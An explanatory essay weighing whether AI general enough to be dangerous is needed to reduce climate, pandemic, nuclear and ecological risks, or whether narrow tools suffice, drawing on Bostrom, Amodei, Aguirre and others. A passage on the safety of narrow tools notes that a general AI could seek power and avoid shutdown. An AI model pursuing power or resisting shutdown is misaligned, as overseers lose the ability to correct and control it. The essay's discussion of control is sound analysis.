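# Climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and ecological collapse: which need general AI and which narrow tools could address

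## Narrow AI, general AI and the four risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all intellectual work and can pursue goals on its own. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, and many of the people involved think it is dangerous. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction.

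Supporters of AGI reply that doing without it is also dangerous, because climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and ecological collapse already threaten very large numbers of people, and a capable enough machine might help prevent them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a version of this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in practically every field. He writes that if such a system did what people wanted, it could advise them on world-scale decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons.

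If AGI is dangerous but would protect people from other disasters, it matters which of those disasters can only be addressed with AGI. Specialised software that poses little danger of its own might remove some of the obstacles to addressing them, while others may be beyond any software. Bostrom declines to draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence because the timing argument does not depend on where the line falls. Identifying the disasters that require AGI does depend on such lines, especially the one between general and narrow systems.

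### Autonomy, generality and capability

Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties, all of which come in degrees. Autonomy is how much a system acts without outside input or oversight. Generality is the breadth of its tasks and its ability to adapt to new ones. Capability, which Aguirre calls intelligence, is competence at cognitive tasks.

Narrow AI is built for one task or field, such as predicting protein shapes or the weather. Its developers choose a score that measures success at that task, adjust the system until it scores well, and must retrain it to do something else. General-purpose AI can handle a wide range of tasks, including many its developers never trained it to do. Aguirre adds that general systems are less predictable. A chess program may play a move that no human foresaw, but it will only play chess, whereas even the range of things a general system may do is hard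 to foresee. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 to generate text, and the model turned out to have abilities that nobody at the company had predicted or intended.

Three kinds of AI system show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape into which a protein folds from the sequence of its building blocks. It is extremely good at this and does almost nothing else, and a biologist decides what to do with each prediction. A basic chatbot can discuss nearly any subject but leaves the user to act on its answers. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research, released in early 2025, takes a question, works through many steps of searching and reading, and returns a report.

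| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Very low | Low |
| AlphaFold | Low | Very low | Very high in its field |
| Basic chatbot | Low | High | Uneven, often good |
| Research agent | Moderate | Fairly high | Uneven, often good |
| AGI | High | High | High |

Aguirre defines AGI as AI that is high on all three properties at once, and tool AI as AI that stays under human control because it lacks at least one of them. *Engineering the future*, a chapter in the web edition of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives as its mildest examples the bidding bot, a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable) and AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. Systems that are high on two of the properties are more useful and need far more careful management. A tool can still do harm, as a chainsaw can.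 Aguirre also claims that tools could supply nearly everything people want from AGI, but this does not follow from the definition.

Some definitions of AGI don't include autonomy. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework uses much the same three axes, but, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, it grades autonomy separately, as a matter of how people and the system work together. A machine that could answer any question at expert level but never took an action would be AGI under DeepMind's framework and a tool under Aguirre's. If the obstacle on climate or disease is a lack of answers, such a machine might supply them without the independence that makes AGI hard to control.

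Definitions of AGI also differ in how well a system must perform. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard that no individual human meets. The "Competent" level in DeepMind's framework requires only that a system match the median skilled adult on most tasks.

### How general the models of late 2026 are

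The split between narrow and general AI is too coarse for present systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, sorts agents into five levels of generality, the highest covering the entire range of human cognitive tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed the scale partly to correct the DeepMind framework, which, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised for treating generality as binary.

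The leading models of late 2026 fall roughly in the upper middle of any such scale, and people routinely use them as agents. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that this length doubled about every four months on METR's original plot. An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were still gaining fast. Their tests cover work relevant to AI research and development, so they are better evidence of autonomy and capability than of breadth.

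AI models perform worse on tasks where nobody can check success automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, which matters in problems where the parties disagree about what would count as a solution.

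General AI already exists to a considerable degree, so the practical decision is how much further to go. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Some of the technology's strongest opponents draw the line in a similar place. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats superintelligence as a more important threshold than AGI. Anyone who justifies the next step by pointing to other disasters therefore has to show that a system well beyond present models would prevent something that those models and narrow tools together would not.

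### The four risks

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Every existential disaster is also a catastrophe, but most conceivable catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild. A 2022 U.S. law defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction alone, and defines global catastrophic risk to cover anything that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale.

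The 2022 act also required the government to assess these dangers, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, carried out the assessment. Most of what follows on the first three risks comes from their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

**Climate change** is long-term warming caused by greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. Willis and colleagues expect it to cause deaths, disruption, failing ecosystems and slower economic growth. They think 2°C of warming would be catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world as a whole. They see global catastrophe as possible only above 4°C, a level of warming they consider unlikely.

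**A pandemic** is the worldwide spread of an infectious disease. It may begin with a natural spillover from animals, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, so discussion of existential outcomes focuses on engineered pathogens, whose makers could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. The evidence on these is thinnest. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for assessing accidents or attacks.

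**Nuclear war** could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, according to the same assessment. Of these three risks, the report's summary of worst consequences mentions extinction only for nuclear war, through severe ecological damage. The danger can also change very quickly because it depends on the decisions of a few leaders.

**Ecological collapse** is the breakdown of living systems, such as soils, forests, fisheries and pollinating insects, that supply food, clean water and a stable environment. Congress did not name it among the examples in the 2022 act, and Willis and colleagues did not assess it separately. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* puts Earth-system tipping first among its risks. Tipping means that a forest, ice sheet or ocean current passes a threshold and then keeps changing by itself. A large enough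 collapse would be a catastrophe through hunger alone, but extinction would probably require something else to happen at the same time, such as a war over the remaining resources.

The four risks overlap. A warmer climate damages ecosystems, and nuclear war would damage both the climate and ecosystems. Willis and colleagues count interactions among hazards as one of the main influences on how overall risk changes.

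### Background risk and transition risk

Bostrom compares the decision about superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of a fatal heart attack every day. The operation carries a much larger risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years of life.

The daily danger is a background risk, which accumulates for as long as the dangerous situation lasts. The danger of the operation is a transition risk, which the patient takes once, in passing from one situation to another. If the background risk is *p* per day, the chance of surviving *n* days is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 300 and the operation kills 1 patient in 10. Although the risk on any one day is small, the chance of dying within 180 days is about 45 per cent, so the operation is clearly the better choice. A patient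 might still postpone it for a few weeks if a more skilful surgeon were about to arrive.

The argument for AGI compares the yearly chances of nuclear war, pandemic and environmental disaster to a disease, and the arrival of superintelligence to an operation. Bostrom argues that refusing the operation is also risky, which seems right. But the comparison holds only to the extent that AI would reduce these risks. A bypass restores the blood supply to the heart, whereas nobody knows how much of the risk of nuclear war an AI could remove. Supporters of AGI can count in its favour only the share of the background risk it would remove, minus any risk it adds. The added risk may not be small, since Willis and colleagues list the amplification of nuclear, pandemic and climate risks among the most significant consequences of AI.

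### What holds progress back

How much of the background risk AI could remove depends on why people have not already removed it. The reasons fall roughly into four kinds, though the labels are not meant as a standard classification.

A **knowledge limit** exists where progress depends on solving an open scientific or engineering problem. Supervolcanoes are a clear example. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent an eruption, only highly speculative proposals. More money or goodwill would not change that without a discovery.

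A **labour limit** exists where experts know the method but there are too few skilled people to apply it. For example, a rural hospital may have a good scanner but no radiologist to read the images.

A **physical limit** exists where progress depends on construction, manufacture, trials or natural processes that take time. With good enough software, an engineer can design a bridge in an afternoon, but the concrete will still need weeks to harden.

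An **agreement limit** exists where progress depends on the consent, money or cooperation of parties whose interests conflict. Keep the Future Human includes both climate change and antibiotic resistance in this category, because each is worse than it need be for nearly everyone when whoever acts first would lose out. Doctors have long understood that heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but each patient, farmer and drug company still has reasons to go on using or selling antibiotics.

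Most real problems involve several of these limits, and removing one often exposes another. It therefore helps to ask of each problem how much of the delay would remain if a perfect answer to the technical question arrived tomorrow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new antibiotic needs twelve years to reach patients, four for finding the molecule and eight for trials, approval and production. Having the right molecule tomorrow would save four of those years. The saving would be larger if we also counted the years that companies lose on molecules that fail in trials.

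If having the answer would remove most of the delay, the obstacle was knowledge, and the next question is whether a narrow system could have found that answer. If much of the delay would remain, its cause matters. A shortage of skilled labour favours the argument for AGI, which is defined by its ability to do the work of skilled people in every field. AGI could do less about physical delays, though better planning and fewer failed attempts can shorten them. Where the delay comes from a lack of agreement, the two camps largely keep to their usual positions. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would help people coordinate, and Aguirre hopes that much more modest AI tools would.

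The test has two weaknesses. First, it works only if "technical question" means a question of science or engineering. Otherwise, an optimist could include "how do we get rival governments to sign?" because a superintelligence might find the answer. Every obstacle would then count as a knowledge limit, and the test could not distinguish between them. The claim that a superintelligence could persuade governments needs separate evidence. The second weakness is harder to avoid. A technical answer can change what people will agree to, because governments that will not pay for an expensive remedy may adopt a cheap one without a treaty.

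## The case that reducing these risks requires general AI

Supporters of AGI have written far more about how it would reduce other risks than about why narrower tools could not. Bostrom and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, make two of the fullest cases. Bostrom expects superintelligence to help keep the peace, while Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI makes peace more likely.

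### Dangers that people make

Bostrom argues that the worst dangers now come from human technology. Humanity has survived eruptions and meteor impacts for tens of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to wipe it out soon, but it has no such record with nuclear weapons or designed viruses (Bostrom 2009). One of his examples is a virus that spreads and mutates as easily as influenza and kills as reliably as HIV. In his 2026 paper, he adds that existential risk will probably rise even without superintelligence, as other powerful technologies appear.

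Bostrom's hope that superintelligence could counter such dangers rests on a very broad definition of it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined it as an intellect far superior to any human's in wisdom and social skills as well as in science. He found it hard to think of any problem that it could not solve or at least help solve. He wrote that it could eliminate disease and environmental destruction if it had advanced nanotechnology, which would let it build things molecule by molecule. He also thought it would be better than people at predicting the results of policies.

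Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence. A system that beats the best people at science, planning and persuasion will do better wherever a lack of those skills is the obstacle, but the definition does not show how much of the risk of war or warming comes from a lack of skill. The calculations in Bostrom's 2026 paper do not show this either, because their results depend mainly on the prospect of superintelligence slowing or reversing ageing. In a note to the version he posted online, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this out because the text was already too long. His remarks about war and bioweapons are therefore conjectures, though reasonable ones.

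### The order of arrival

In his more developed argument, made in 2003, Bostrom compared two orders in which superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology might arrive. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive its use in war or terrorism and, later, the arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, people who survive its arrival will have its help with nanotechnology. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

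Bostrom returned to the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligence would reduce the existential risk from nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not reduce the risk from superintelligence. He also expected superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural dangers such as asteroids and natural pandemics, though he thought these comparatively small. He expected it to reduce the risk of accidents too, because it would be "less likely to make mistakes".

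Algebra shows what the argument assumes. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, *t* the chance that the other technology causes one if people face it alone, and *u* the chance that it does if they have a superintelligence to help them. The chance of surviving both technologies is (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) if superintelligence comes first and (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*) if it comes second, so superintelligence first is better whenever *u* is smaller than *t*. With invented values of 20 per cent for *s*, 10 per cent for *t* and 1 per cent for *u*, the chance of survival is about 79 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 72 per cent if it comes second.

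This comparison assumes that *s* is the same in both orders, but researchers have more time to make superintelligence safe if it comes later. If the extra years cut *s* from 20 to 10 per cent, the chance of surviving with superintelligence second rises to 81 per cent, and waiting becomes the better choice. Bostrom also assumed that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people cannot avoid the risk. If governments could stop anyone from building it indefinitely, people would face only the other technology, with a 90 per cent chance of survival in this example.

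The argument also fits the four risks less well than it fits nanotechnology. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and warming and ecosystem loss are under way. An earlier superintelligence could shorten people's exposure to these dangers, but it can no longer come before them. The argument could still apply to engineered pathogens. According to notes on Bostrom's views published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), technologies for biological warfare are very likely to increase existential risk, and more basic tools such as gene synthesis are also likely to.

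AI short of superintelligence may also make engineered pathogens a danger sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the challenges of a period of very rapid AI-driven progress. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. On this evidence, the danger from engineered pathogens could grow for years before any superintelligence is available to counter it.

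In *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a discussion from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant objected that using AGI to stop the misuse of other technologies would require total surveillance. The objection is weaker for defences such as vaccines, which protect people without surveillance.

### Nuclear war as the route from crisis to collapse

Another argument for AGI starts from the risk of nuclear war. Financial crashes, failed harvests and border disputes seldom threaten civilisation by themselves, and technology and trade soften many of them. But they make war more likely, and a war between nuclear powers can escalate. On this view, a hotter, more crowded world is an existential danger mainly because some governments have nuclear weapons, so climate change and ecological collapse matter partly as causes of nuclear war.

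The next step in the argument is that nuclear war is a background risk, like that of the heart patient who puts off an operation. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year would add up to about 63 per cent over a century, and a 0.1 per cent chance to about 10 per cent. Unless the yearly chance keeps falling, a nuclear war will happen sooner or later, through a technical fault or a political mistake.

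Social development might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Countries whose wealth comes from skill and technology gain less from conquest than countries whose wealth comes from land, and trade and personal ties between elites give countries more to lose from war. From the end of the Cold War to the mid-2010s, this seemed to be happening. Since then, Xi Jinping has replaced collective leadership in China with personal rule, Russia has invaded Ukraine, and North Korea has enlarged its arsenal. People who find the argument convincing conclude that human institutions make too many mistakes to manage nuclear weapons safely forever. They want governments to use AGI because they expect it to predict the results of policies better than any ministry and, not being human, to have no national loyalty. They expect countries that follow its advice to prosper and others to copy them.

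The early steps seem broadly right, and RAND's researchers also treat interactions among hazards as important. But those steps support anything that lowers the risk of nuclear war, including arms control and better warning systems. Only the last step requires AGI, and it is the weakest. The company or government that trains and owns the system will have a nationality and interests, even if the system has none. Rivals may see a country that follows the system's advice as a threat. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom expected superintelligence to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. If one government expected another to obtain such weapons, it would have a reason to attack before they were ready.

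A common objection is that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave none. Defenders of the argument answer that the survivors would live under militarised states that fought further nuclear wars, and that one of these states would eventually build AGI for much worse purposes than today's democracies. This answer has some merit, but it depends on a guess about politics after a nuclear war and on the assumption that societies now racing each other to build AGI would build it well.

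### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's case is more detailed and more cautious. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system he calls "powerful AI" because he dislikes the term AGI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work on a task for days or weeks without supervision. Its owners could run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, creating "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The system would be AGI under Aguirre's definition, since it is highly autonomous, general and capable.

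Amodei then asks what would still hold such a country back. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding one more unit of something while everything else stays the same. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. Extra intelligence may add equally little where something else is scarce, and he lists five things that could be:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
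- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are inherently complex. In a chaotic system, even a vast increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.
- Human beings impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trial rules, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws are absolute.

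In the previous section's terms, the speed of the outside world and the laws of physics are physical limits, and human constraints include most agreement limits. Missing data and complexity are knowledge limits that thinking alone may not remove. Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. Bolder optimists are right that nobody can be confident that any particular bottleneck has no way around it, but that uncertainty does not justify counting on finding one.

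Amodei's strongest claims are about biology. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He contrasts this with the common view among biologists that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, including reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases.

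He supports this with the history of past discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This is evidence that ingenuity is scarce, but it comes from successes, and equally ingenious projects may have failed because of problems with the cells or the data.

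Other heads of AI companies make similar claims about science. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described superintelligent AI as the ultimate tool for speeding up discovery, and Altman has said that advanced AI may even solve physics. All three lead organisations that build and sell AI, and Amodei admits that companies talking about its benefits can sound like propagandists.

On climate change, Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, the removal of carbon from the air, and laboratory-grown meat, which would reduce reliance on factory farming. He accepts that technology is not the only obstacle, but hopes that better technology will make cutting emissions so much cheaper and less disruptive that many objections will disappear. Technology would then solve a problem of political agreement without AI having to persuade any government.

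Amodei is much less hopeful about war, because conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. In 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that cooperate. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) still favours such a coalition, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Peace under this plan depends on one side being much stronger, whereas Bostrom imagines an adviser helping everyone to avoid war.

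His later essays also qualify his hopes for biology. The 2024 forecast covered natural diseases, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei warns that AI will give only limited help in defending against biological attacks, because a pathogen spreads on its own while detection, vaccination and treatment need large numbers of people to organise quickly. He thinks future technology might shift the balance. In the later essay on policy, he notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. He adds that faster approval, which legislators could start working on now, might help with biodefence.

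### Which reasons require a general system

These arguments give five reasons for wanting general AI: speed, scarce expert labour, problems that span several fields, advice or mediation between rivals, and unforeseen dangers. Narrow tools could in principle be enough for the first two. The other three require breadth that no collection of narrow tools has by itself, though people using the tools can supply some of it.

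General AI could speed up research more than a narrow tool, which usually helps with only one step of a longer process. If a tool makes a step instant, and that step took a share *f* of the total time, the project runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Removing a fifth of the time makes the project only 1.25 times as fast, and a tenfold gain requires removing 90 per cent. Amodei therefore has good reason to want a system that can do nearly everything a biologist does. Narrow tools would give the same gain if developers could build one for every slow step. Neither kind of AI would help where the delay comes from the time cells take to grow.

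The same reasoning applies to labour. Millions of copies of one general system could fill vacancies in every profession, whereas developers of narrow tools have to find data and a measure of success for each job. That is a large practical advantage, but developers could in principle build a narrow tool for every known, well-defined task. Amodei mentions a useful middle course, in which a general system designs better specialised tools like AlphaFold. Biologists could then keep using those tools without the general system.

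Problems that cross fields are harder for narrow tools. The delay over CRISPR happened because nobody had connected a fact about bacteria with a need in genetics, and a program trained only to predict protein shapes would not have made that connection. A scientist using several tools might have, but the breadth would then have come from the scientist. An AI that had read all the literature could suggest far more such connections than a scientist could. It would need generality and considerable skill, but not autonomy, because scientists could decide which suggestions to test. It could still be a tool under Aguirre's definition.

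The clearest case for general AI is unforeseen dangers, because developers of a narrow system have to choose what counts as success, and they cannot do that for a danger nobody has thought of. If the danger develops slowly enough, people can build a new tool once they notice it. If it develops in days, a general system that is already running has an advantage, and it may need some autonomy to use it. But climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and ecological collapse are all familiar dangers, so the clearest reason for needing general AI is also the least relevant to them. A new engineered pathogen is a partial exception because its details would be unfamiliar, but some defences that Amodei recommends, such as disinfecting indoor air, do not depend on knowing in advance which pathogen is coming.

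Narrow tools can also help rival governments, for instance by checking satellite images for missile sites. But advising on a whole negotiation takes general ability, because the parties may raise anything from warhead numbers to trade, elections or an old insult. An AI adviser would not need autonomy, since the leaders could still make the decisions.

General ability cannot guarantee that both sides will trust an AI adviser. In his 2026 essay, Amodei describes a "virtual Bismarck" that plans strategy for one country or group. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, has a more hopeful ending. In it, according to Inference Magazine's review, superintelligences negotiate a new world order on behalf of their countries while power concentrates among the people who own or control them. Such negotiators might find agreements that human diplomats would miss, but each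 would work for its own government, and the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

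## The case that narrow tools are enough

Opponents of AGI only need to show that tools would deliver most of its benefits and that the rest are not worth the danger. Aguirre makes this argument most fully. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI systems so that nobody can build AGI, while companies go on developing most other kinds of AI.

### Experts with better tools

Aguirre starts from the point that people have done little so far with the AI they already have. In Keep the Future Human he quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of the GPT-4 generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his claim is easier to believe now.

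An AI system can be excellent without being general. Some of the most capable systems recognise speech, make scientific predictions or play games, and do little else. They can also need little computation to train. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so a cap on training computation low enough to prevent AGI would not affect it. He admits that narrow systems can fail in unusual situations. A self-driving car, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world before it is reliable enough for public roads, even though driving looks like a narrow task. He says developers can address this by building systems between the narrow and general extremes, for instance by using half of the available computation for general training and the other half to make the model superhuman at a few things.

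People using narrow tools would supply the broader knowledge themselves. Amodei wants a country of geniuses in a data centre. Aguirre replies that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and that they want better tools, not replacements. This assumes that there are enough skilled people, which is truer of some fields than of others. A better tool for radiologists doesn't help a rural hospital that has no radiologist, although a narrow program that reads the scans itself might.

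Aguirre concedes that tools would be slower than AGI, for example at curing every disease, and he calls this "a real cost". He gives two reasons to accept the delay. New treatments would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society. People who wait can also still build AGI later, once somebody can guarantee that it is safe, while a rushed attempt that fails could kill everyone, with no chance to try again.

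That asymmetry is the best part of the argument, but it depends on civilisation surviving the wait and on everyone able to build AGI holding back. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic comes first, the benefit may never arrive, which is what supporters of AGI fear. If only one country holds back, that affects only who builds AGI. Aguirre's plan could therefore be held up by a failure to agree, as action on climate change has been.

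### How narrow the tools would have to be

People who say that narrow tools are enough disagree about what counts as a tool. On the strictest view, the world needs only a large collection of specialised systems. Its defenders reject the common assumption that the only alternative to AGI is stagnation. They point out that most successful technology is specialised. Cars and airliners each suit only certain trips, yet such machines have made a world that would seem magical to someone from the seventeenth century. Even electricity, one of the most general technologies, is useful mainly through devices that each do one job.

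Proponents of the strict view also argue that narrow tools are safer. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help an AI achieve almost any broad goal, but only a system that understands its own situation can pursue either. AlphaFold has no model of itself in the world, so it has no reason to resist its users. Controlling narrow AI therefore mostly means controlling the people who develop and use it. Exceptions include a military system trained to protect itself and a network of narrow systems that together come to behave like a general one.

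Defenders of the strict view accept that a superintelligence could do things no narrow network could, and that hundreds of specialised systems might cost more to build than one general system. A harder objection is that science often stalls because nobody has asked the right question, and narrow systems only answer the questions people give them. Defenders reply that people can look for questions too, so AGI would differ only in degree. That is fair when there is time to look, but biologists took 25 years to realise what CRISPR could be used for, and a fast-moving danger would not give them that long.

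Aguirre's own version is looser, because he counts even very general systems as tools as long as people stay in control. He favours systems that combine several AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can follow. He also wants AI to find ways out of disputes in which no side can safely move first, and to act as a neutral mediator between large groups. He thinks current AI could already do this. But mediation takes general ability, so his examples are better evidence that AI doesn't need autonomy than that it doesn't need generality.

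In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes systems that far exceed human ability but concentrate on particular problems and have real limits on their autonomy. He argues that a series of these systems would be easier to align (make them care enough about people not to harm anyone) and to contain (keep them secure and under control) than one system that keeps improving at everything. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could keep the latter kind of system safe.

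His main example is medical diagnosis. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, report that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. The result is still good evidence that a system built for one task can outperform experts at it. It is weaker evidence that people could do without general AI, because MAI-DxO works by coordinating general-purpose language models.

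Suleyman describes three applications, an AI companion, medical diagnosis and clean energy, but only clean energy bears directly on one of the four risks. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI helping to design batteries and materials, but he does not explain why domain-specific systems would be enough to achieve this. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in his approach. Suleyman rejects talk of a race to AGI, and Fortune (2025) describes the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presents the same announcement as an attempt to catch up in that race. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster than his.

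The best-known public appeal on the subject, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, also distinguishes AI tools from superintelligence. The institute, which Aguirre directs, released the statement in October 2025, and it has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. A short introduction adds that innovative AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

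The claim that tools would be enough comes from individual signatories quoted in the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, not from the call or its introduction. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence completely unnecessary and says that controllable tools would deliver the benefits of AI more reliably. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, writes about how to advance towards superintelligence safely, which implies that it may be worth having. The prohibition would also apply only to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a supporter of human-level AGI could sign without contradiction. The signatures are evidence that many people want caution, but they don't show whether tools could provide the benefits people would be giving up.

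### Building the protective tools first

A related proposal is to speed up particular AI applications that reduce risk, so that each arrives before the danger it counters. The proposal does not require anyone to give up general AI. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe it in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

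Bostrom's argument about nanotechnology also depended on the order in which technologies arrive, but here the order concerns many small capabilities instead of one superintelligence. Suppose AI will make a certain kind of biological attack feasible in 24 months, and a system that can detect such an attack early will be ready in 30. People would be exposed for six months. Work that gets the detector ready eight months sooner would close the gap, even though eight months is a small change in the history of the technology.

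Forethought sorts the useful AI applications by what they help people do. Forecasting and fact-checking systems would help people see a challenge coming. Tools for negotiation and for verifying treaty compliance would help rivals agree. Others, such as screening systems that stop malicious customers from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus, would target a single danger. A developer can speed up any of these by collecting specialised data, designing performance tests, building the software around a model, or persuading companies to devote computing power to it. Sometimes the main obstacle has little to do with AI, and it is more useful to improve the interface or build a more trusted brand.

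Anyone can start on this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many parties to agree, so it has a considerable advantage over Aguirre's plan. The gains are limited, though, because companies will build the most profitable applications anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that some applications could arrive only weeks or months sooner and others perhaps years sooner, but find it hard to imagine a gain of decades. They also warn that coordination tools could help a small group seize and hold power, or make threats more credible.

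The proposal leaves open whether narrow tools are enough. It relies on general AI continuing to improve, since much of the preparatory work becomes useful only when a new model is good enough to use it. If governments stopped that progress, people could still build the many applications that the models of late 2026 allow, but those that need stronger models would have to wait. The method is therefore open both to opponents of AGI, who would lose some of its later benefits, and to supporters who want to make AGI's arrival less dangerous.

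### Deaths during the wait

Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that choosing to do without superintelligence also means letting such deaths continue. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that delaying AI by a decade would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. At Bostrom's daily rate, about 620 million people would die in a decade from all causes, so Barnett's figure looks too high, but even a fraction of it would be an enormous loss.

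This objection exposes a weakness in Aguirre's asymmetry, because people who die during a delay never receive the benefits, even if humanity eventually does. Aguirre writes that almost everyone would still receive the rewards, which is true if the wait is a few years but much less true if it is fifty. How much this matters depends partly on whether one counts only people now alive or also the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing.

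AGI would not end deaths from disease on the day it arrived. Researchers designed the first covid-19 vaccines very quickly, and most of the delay before people received them came from trials and manufacture. Bostrom similarly argues that AI just short of AGI is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach the whole world. He expects superintelligence to do far better, and it might, by finding more reliable ways to test drugs or by planning every step of production and delivery. But some of the delays that would slow narrow tools would also slow AGI.

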